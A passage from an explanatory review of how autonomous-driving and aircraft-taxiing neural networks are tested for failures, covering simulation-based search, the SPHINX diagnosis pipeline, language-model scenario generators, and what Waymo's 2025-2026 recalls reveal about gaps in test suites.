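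They also tested whether an engineer could find failures without simulating the taxiing, by looking only for images on which TaxiNet's estimates had large errors. The states with large errors were a poor match for the states from which the aircraft left the runway. In some states the error was large but the aircraft stayed on the runway, probably because the controller corrected the error later. In others the error was small but led to further errors until the aircraft left the runway. Raising or lowering the threshold for a "large" error did not solve the problem.

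Suppose the aircraft is 3 metres right of the centreline and TaxiNet estimates 5 metres. This 2-metre error only makes the controller turn the aircraft back more sharply. A smaller error in the other direction, close to the edge, can delay a turn that the aircraft needs immediately. A test suite that ranks images by average error would treat the first case as worse, even though the second is more dangerous.

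The researchers also trained five versions of TaxiNet from different starting values and treated disagreement between them as a warning. This worked no better, because all five gave the wrong answer with high confidence in some unsafe states and disagreed in some safe ones.

The researchers then used the failure set to label images as safe or unsafe, and trained a detector on images from three runways in the morning and at night. In evening tests on all five runways, with a cautious threshold, it caught an average of 99.2 per cent of unsafe images and classified 89.8 per cent of all images correctly. On one of the two new runways, it classified only 70 to 72 per cent of images correctly, and almost all the errors were false alarms. It was also poor at predicting failures caused by yellow lines, which none of its training runways had. When the aircraft slowed down each time the detector raised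 an alarm, the share of starting states from which it left the runway fell from 25.8 to 14.8 per cent.

### Explaining a failure before searching for more

A search guided only by crashes can't distinguish a car that crashed because it noticed a vehicle too late from one that noticed it in time but steered badly. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, published in June, therefore examine the policy before generating new scenarios. SPHINX takes a simulated drive and computes three quantities for each frame t:

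- Γ_t, the share of the policy's attribution map that falls outside regions relevant to driving, such as lanes and nearby vehicles
- U_t, the uncertainty of the steering, throttle and brake commands when the policy runs several times with small random changes
- Δ_t, the change in the commands since the previous frame

A weighted sum of these ranks the frames:

ρ_t = λ_g Γ_t + λ_u U_t + λ_Δ Δ_t

Software groups the high-ranking frames into short sequences. A vision-language model classifies the policy's behaviour in each sequence as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable, and writes a diagnosis. A language model then plans a scenario that should expose the same weakness, and a program converts the plan into a simulator script. SPHINX repairs or rejects scenarios that don't run, are physically impossible, have other vehicles breaking traffic rules or no longer show the diagnosed failure. The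 policy then trains on the accepted scenarios, and the process repeats.

Do and colleagues applied this to four driving policies and compared it with two earlier methods that generate scenarios with language models. ChatScene turns written descriptions into simulations, and LLM-Attacker selects vehicles to act as attackers. The table gives the average share of test scenarios that each policy completed without an infraction:

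| Policy | Before retraining | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22.1% | 41.9% | 57.5% | 85.7% |
| TransFuser | 31.0% | 49.8% | 65.3% | 88.3% |
| TCP | 37.1% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 93.4% |
| RAP-ResNet | 30.8% | 52.9% | 68.2% | 92.1% |

The differences are large but hard to interpret. The researchers pooled critical scenarios from all the methods to make the test set, and they don't report keeping the training scenarios out of it. If SPHINX contributed many of the scenarios, the policies it retrained had an advantage. The experiment also doesn't test SPHINX without the diagnosis, so it can't show how much the diagnosis contributed. One of the five test categories is "wrong-way driver", although the traffic-rule check should exclude such vehicles.

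Some evidence suggests that the attribution maps identify what the policy uses. In one 13-frame sequence, masking the highlighted regions changed the steering, while masking the same number of random patches left it almost unchanged. But a policy that brakes for painted stripes could still go undetected. The stripes lie on the road, which counts as relevant, so Γ would be low. The policy would brake confidently and steadily on a painted crossing, so U and Δ would be low too.

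### Language models and world models

SPHINX uses a language model to write scenarios, which is now a common approach. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work and distinguishes several kinds of generator. Language models can write scenario descriptions and simulator scripts. Vision-language models can work from images as well as text, such as a photograph of a junction. Diffusion models turn random noise into images, video or other data, and world models are learned simulators of the kind Cui and colleagues studied.

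The difference between a script and a generated scene is important for finding unlisted properties. An engineer can read a script, change one line and run it again. A language model may also add something the engineer did not think of, such as a roadworker in reflective strips. But the simulator can run the script only if it has a suitable 3D model, and SPHINX's checks would repair or reject a scenario that needed a missing one. The addition could therefore be removed before any test.

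A world model needs no library of 3D models and can vary clothing, paint and light without anyone listing the variations. However, like the image generator in Mozumder and colleagues' tests, it will probably reproduce the correlations in its training data. It may also fail to produce what the engineer requested, as Cui and colleagues found with DriveArena. Generative models also often handle under-represented data poorly, which is a serious weakness in a tool for finding rare failures. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a review of 91 studies by Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), lists this among the models' common limitations, along with high computing costs.

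### Crashes that no driver could avoid

An optimiser that gets credit for collisions may simply make other vehicles drive into the car. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, collected figures from studies that had worked out who was responsible:

| Source of the crashes | Crashes examined | Not attributable to the tested car |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
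| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| Random starts in CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 25 (24%) |
| Random starts, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |

A simple calculation can remove some of these. If a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, the braking formula used earlier for the crossing gives a required deceleration of 10.3 metres per second squared, which is more than an ordinary car can manage. A stricter check is to run a competent reference driver through the same scenario and keep the crash only if that driver avoids it. Li and colleagues note that building such a driver can be as hard as building the system under test. The check can also discard a fair test that is too difficult for the reference driver.

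They also question the assumption that a system that passes a hard test will pass easier ones, which did not hold for most of the eight open driving systems they tested. This is a particular problem when the system uses a shortcut. A policy that brakes for crosswalk stripes might stop for a person who steps onto a crossing at the last moment, but hit someone on an unpainted road even with plenty of time to stop. A search that looks only for situations with little time to react would test the wrong cases.

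### What the simulator leaves out or adds

A search can vary only what its parameters control, directly or indirectly. If the simulated runway had lacked the marking, no starting position would have revealed TaxiNet's problem with it.

A simulator can also include a property but render it badly. Reflective strips send headlamp light back towards the car, so at night they look different from pale cloth. A simulator that draws them as pale cloth would leave out the bright, separate shapes that may have caused the braking systems to fail in Kidd and Spivey's tests. Its tests would miss the failure even though they include reflective clothing.

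The opposite problem arises when the simulator adds something that does not exist on real roads. If every simulated pedestrian has an unnaturally sharp outline, a policy trained there may learn to brake for sharp outlines. No search in that simulator would expose the flaw, and the policy could then miss real people. Do and colleagues warn that scenario generators may also exploit loopholes in the simulator, producing failures that reveal no meaningful weakness.

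More realistic rendering reduces both problems, but the engineer still needs real data to find out whether the remaining differences matter to a particular network. Leclerc and colleagues collected such data by photographing real versions of their rendered objects. For TaxiNet, an engineer could take photographs from the wing of a real aircraft near a side marking, with the marking covered in half of them. If the estimated position changed as it did in X-Plane, the weakness would not be an artefact of the simulator. Since the photographs would not respond to the steering, the engineer would still need a simulator or a supervised runway trial to find out whether the error takes the aircraft off the runway.

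## What incidents on public roads show about test gaps

Incidents on public roads can reveal properties that nobody thought to include in a test. They are most useful when the maker explains what the software did. In the United States, a maker that recalls a product must describe the defect to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator. Waymo filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, involving school buses, flooded roads, freeway work zones, closed lanes and police directing traffic.

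An incident may occur because the test suite didn't include the situation, because the system missed a cue such as a sign, or because it detected everything it needed and still chose the wrong action. More perception tests can reveal that a system misses signs, but a system that detects a sign and still drives on will pass those tests.

### The school-bus recall

According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on 22 September 2025. The bus's red lights were flashing, and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, was extended. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side.

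School districts reported more cases. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) gives 19 in Austin since the start of the school year. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) gives six in Atlanta, including at least three in which the car crossed a double yellow line.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why a car waiting for a school bus could move off while the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out. The software has features that stop the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it could determine that the waiting car was in the way. These features were not new, but the behaviour appeared only with a release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.

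The cars were already stopping for the bus, so the problem was mostly a wrong decision after correct detection. A test that ended once the car had stopped would have recorded a pass. Separate tests of the prediction method and the rule about blocking buses might also have recorded passes, because the fault came from how the two interacted.

Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November so that they prioritise waiting for the bus over clearing its path. Waymo linked the behaviour to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It told KSAT that the updates had brought performance to "a level better than human drivers".

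### Incidents after the update

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin passed another school bus. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal body that investigates transport accidents, the car first stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped. Re-testing the driving software alone would not have exposed this failure, because the wrong answer came from a person.

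NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked, on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. NHTSA said it did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

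The update may have prevented many incidents even though most of those counted happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine school weeks before the update was complete, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between then and the query. If there was one incident a week before the update and the update prevented 70 per cent of them, there would be 9 incidents before it and about 11 after. The count is consistent with a large improvement, but not with a complete fix. The lack of recent citations also suggests improvement, although schools close in summer and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation.

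### Flooded roads and freeway work zones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. It would have passed a test that only required it to detect the water and slow down.

The software may have lacked information it needed. The car could have detected the water without measuring its depth, which it would need to tell a puddle from a flood. The filing limits the defect to higher-speed roads, so a paired test could use the same water and change the speed limit. If the car stops only on the slower road, the speed limit or something that depends on it affects the decision.

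As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from such roads. This narrows the ODD but doesn't change how a car decides whether to enter water, so a car that comes upon unexpected water may still drive into it. NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 incidents in freeway work zones. Six happened in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, when the cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when the cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes these seven to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the work zone, or both.

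An engineer could separate the two explanations by presenting the same cones with and without another hazard nearby. A car that enters the closed lane with no other hazard nearby has probably failed to recognise the closure. If it enters only when there is a hazard to avoid, misplaced priority is more likely. The 13 incidents happened on just three days, so several cars may have met the same closure, and there could be far fewer than 13 distinct situations.

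After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. The Bay Area incidents came about four weeks after those in Phoenix. A software update in June improved recognition of work zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

### Closed lanes and a hidden police officer

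Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that each covers 4,488 vehicles.

The recall for closed lanes followed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. TecnoAndroid also describes a car that tried to overtake police cars forming a rolling roadblock and briefly used the shoulder. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's vehicle regulator barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide while it worked on a remedy. The June update had evidently not prepared the cars for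 every kind of closure, but the published accounts don't establish whether the old faults returned or new ones appeared.

The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision on 8 May. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Passing traffic then hid the officer from view, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an account of the filing on the car-news site AutoSpies. The junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November.

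A test catalogue could easily include an officer who signals "stop" and stays in view. To find this failure, the engineer also has to test what happens when the officer goes out of view after signalling.

### What the filings leave out

None of these cases proves that a network had learned a shortcut, because the public accounts don't identify which property of the input led to the decision. The school-bus filing comes closest because it includes an intermediate judgement, that the car was blocking the bus. But it doesn't specify what in the scene led to that judgement, or whether the priority given to clearing the path came from training or from a rule an engineer wrote.

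The field for the cause of the defect is blank in all the filings on school buses, floods and work zones. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for much more, including how the system made its decisions in each incident and how it detects and classifies stopped school buses. NHTSA also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which an investigator would need to know to calculate a failure rate from the number of incidents.

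The filings don't describe Waymo's test suite either, so an outsider can't tell whether the tests left out a situation or included it but set the pass mark too low.

The recalls are also weak evidence about overall safety. As described earlier, Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. In NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the company also claimed 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries. NPR adds that two independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer. The school-bus incidents are compatible with these findings because crash rates don't count a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone.

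A collision can also occur without any gap in the tests. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 before contact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). This is a familiar test scenario, and the car may not have had room to stop. Federal investigations are still open.

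### A better re-test for the school bus

Suppose engineers rebuild the Atlanta scene in a simulator, and the updated car waits until the bus folds its arm and turns off its lights. The car may be responding to the lights, the arm or the yellow paint, or it may wait 30 seconds at any large vehicle. Any of these rules can pass the test. Replaying more recorded bus stops would do little to show which rule the car follows, because the paint, flashing lights and extended arm nearly always occur together.

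A better re-test varies these properties independently:

| Property | Values |
|---|---|
| Bus colour | Yellow, white, blue |
| Red lights | Off, half of them flashing, all flashing |
| Stop arm | Folded, partly extended, fully extended |
| Occlusion | None, bus partly hidden throughout, signals hidden after the car stops |
| Car's lane position | Behind the bus, nearest oncoming lane, farther oncoming lane, side street |

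The 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324 combinations take less than six hours to simulate at one minute each. Some, such as an extended arm with the lights off, would be very rare on a real road, but testing them shows which signal the car responds to. If the car waits for a yellow bus but drives past an otherwise identical white one, its decision depends on colour.

The car should wait if any red lights are flashing or the arm is at least partly out, as in 288 of the combinations. In the other 36, it should drive on when the way is clear. Engineers should report the two groups separately, because a car that stopped for every bus and never moved again would still pass 89 per cent of the tests. The tests should also vary how long the car must wait, so that a car that waits for a fixed period fails.

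On a test track, 12 well-chosen tests are enough for full pairwise coverage. Such a set may include only one test with both signals off, so engineers should add a few more of those.

The incidents suggest two further properties: whether the car appears to be blocking the bus, and whether the remote worker answers correctly. If each property has two possible values, the total rises to 1,296 combinations, or just under 22 hours. For runs with a wrong answer, the engineers have to decide whether the car should keep waiting when its own sensors still detect a signal.

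The old software should go through the same tests. If it never moves off too early, the simulation probably lacks whatever triggered the failure on the road, and a pass by the new software means little. Keeping some streets and bus models from the people who write the fix also helps, because they then can't tailor the fix to those scenes.

### Generating scenarios from crash records

Designing tests by hand from each incident takes a lot of work. Parashar and Fan (2026) automated much of it in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*. They started with 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles reported to NHTSA, of which 1,911 had a published description. From those, they kept only the 235 in which both vehicles were going straight or turning left or right, because their simulator could easily reproduce those movements.

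A template specifies the road type, the two vehicles' movements and whether there is a work zone. The records contained 14 of the 25 templates the researchers allowed. One of these, in which both vehicles go straight through an intersection with no work zone, accounted for 104 of the 235 crashes. Only nine crashes involved a work zone.

To avoid testing the common case repeatedly, the researchers sorted the crashes into 20 groups by template and written description, and generated one scenario for each group. A language model rewrote the description to suit the simulator and converted it into settings such as speeds and starting gaps. If the first run did not end in a collision, the model adjusted the settings once to bring the vehicles closer together.

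Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched their template fully. Only the four with a work zone ended in a collision on the first run, and the language model had added one of those work zones by mistake. The adjustment reduced the smallest gap in 14 of the other 16. The grouping helped, because 20 crashes drawn at random from the 235 would include fewer than one with a work zone on average.

Parashar and Fan tested a driving policy called the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed mainly from the gap to the vehicle ahead. They observed that it reacted less to cones than to larger vehicles. This is a weakness, but the experiment could not reveal a visual shortcut because the policy doesn't use camera images. The researchers plan to extend the method to visual conditions.

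The test scenarios can also differ from the original crashes. When a record contained no useful description, the language model invented one. In one group, the automated car turns left, but the generated description has it going straight. The templates include only properties that the simulator supports, so the method can omit the detail that mattered in the original crash.

Crash records would not have led to the school-bus tests, because Waymo reported no collisions from that defect. Parashar and Fan designed the generation step to work with other failure records, so engineers could also give it traffic citations, recall filings or descriptions of video from school-bus cameras.
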